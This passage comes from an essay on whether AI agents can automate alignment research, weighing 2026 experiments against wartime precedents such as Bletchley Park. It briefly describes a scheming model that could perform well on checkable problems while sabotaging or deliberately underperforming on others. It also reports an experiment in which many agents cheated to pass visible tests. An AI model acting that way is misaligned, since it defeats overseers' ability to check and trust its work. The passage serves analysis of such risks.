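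Anthropic's experiments in August 2026 give this some support. The company had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. In the main experiment, the best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen. However, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full paper on that experiment, notes that fixes were judged on benchmarks chosen in advance, unlike research in which flawed human judgment could let errors through.

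Bowkis and colleagues doubt that success on problems people can check will reliably predict success on problems they can't. They also point out that existing debate methods do not show how to combine many related pieces of evidence. Carlsmith accepts that a final verdict on safety is partly conceptual, but is cautiously optimistic that building the first trustworthy automated researchers will not require major conceptual advances.

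Scheming would undermine much of his case, as he recognizes. Earlier employers had to worry about spies, but they could assume most of their staff wanted the work to succeed. A scheming model could behave well on the problems people can check, then sabotage the others or deliberately underperform on them.

### Intelligence or institutions?

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that useful automation of alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers limit it more than a lack of intelligence does. The paper disputes the idea that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable. Some researchers and forecasters have relied on that idea to predict that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

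Biologists could use AlphaFold's predictions quickly because they already had a shared archive of protein structures and a regular prediction contest, both decades old. If alignment needs similar institutions, 6 to 12 months is very little time to build them. But Hut 6 had a trained team within about eight months of Welchman's arrival at Bletchley Park, so people can build some institutions quickly when they know what to prepare for.

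The main shortage may instead be good judgment about what to study. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, alignment researcher Africa (2026) predicted in March that AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. Africa thought the harder part was turning vague worries into precise questions, such as by defining deceptive alignment exactly enough to be confident that a test measures it. Africa did not expect AI to replace that judgment within 18 months, but a better model might eventually do so without any change in institutions. Anthropic suggests that agents could also partly make up for poor judgment by trying very many ideas.

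One reply to the position paper is that capable enough AI would build its own institutions. Agents can already plan, review and manage, and people may not be very good at organizing them. Anthropic's agents made much less progress when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When they could choose their own steps, they tested ideas with small experiments before running large ones. Liu compared ways of organizing agents, using simulations and records of real agents at work. Imitating human teams often worked less well than giving agents a shared, lasting record of the work, because it added handoffs and discussions among agents that made the same errors.

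This reply is most convincing for work that agents can do among themselves. It is weaker when they need something only people can give, such as a larger computing budget, access to a secret model or a decision to delay a release. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park could organize their own sections but had to ask Churchill for typists.

If agents design the system that checks agents' work, somebody still has to judge that system, which may be as hard as judging the research. Small mistakes in the system's rules could also affect every copy of an agent. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a sentence that said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

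### The surges people remember

Even where AI closely resembles an earlier surge, the precedent can mislead because successes leave better records than failures. Suppose 100 institutions go through a surge and 20 handle it well. In 90 of the 100, including 18 of the successes, the person in charge can ask the top leadership directly for help. A historian who studies only the successes will find this access in 90% of them and may credit it for their success, although it was equally common among the failures.

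The wartime precedents may be unrepresentative, since Vannevar Bush could go directly to Roosevelt and the head of Coastal Command's research section could go directly to the commander in chief. Many of the accounts also come from people who took part, such as Welchman, the RAF's scientists and the leaders of OSRD. Changes within one organization are better evidence. Fighter Command's research section did worse after it moved away from headquarters, which is a stronger reason to believe in embedding researchers than the fame of the scientists who practiced it. Studies that compare similar groups, such as Borjas and Doran's study of mathematicians, also depend less on which stories people chose to preserve.

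Some failures are well documented, including de Prony's unused tables and the doubling of the NIH's budget. But organizations seldom record that they overlooked a useful result. Appleyard's analysis of convoys, which nobody acted on in 1918, probably attracted attention later only because another war showed its value.

The records can also exaggerate some difficulties, because shortages produce complaints, like the codebreakers' letter to Churchill, while a review system that keeps up with its work leaves little for historians to find. On balance, the famous cases probably make absorption look easier than it usually is, because so many of them had generous funding for a war or a national goal.
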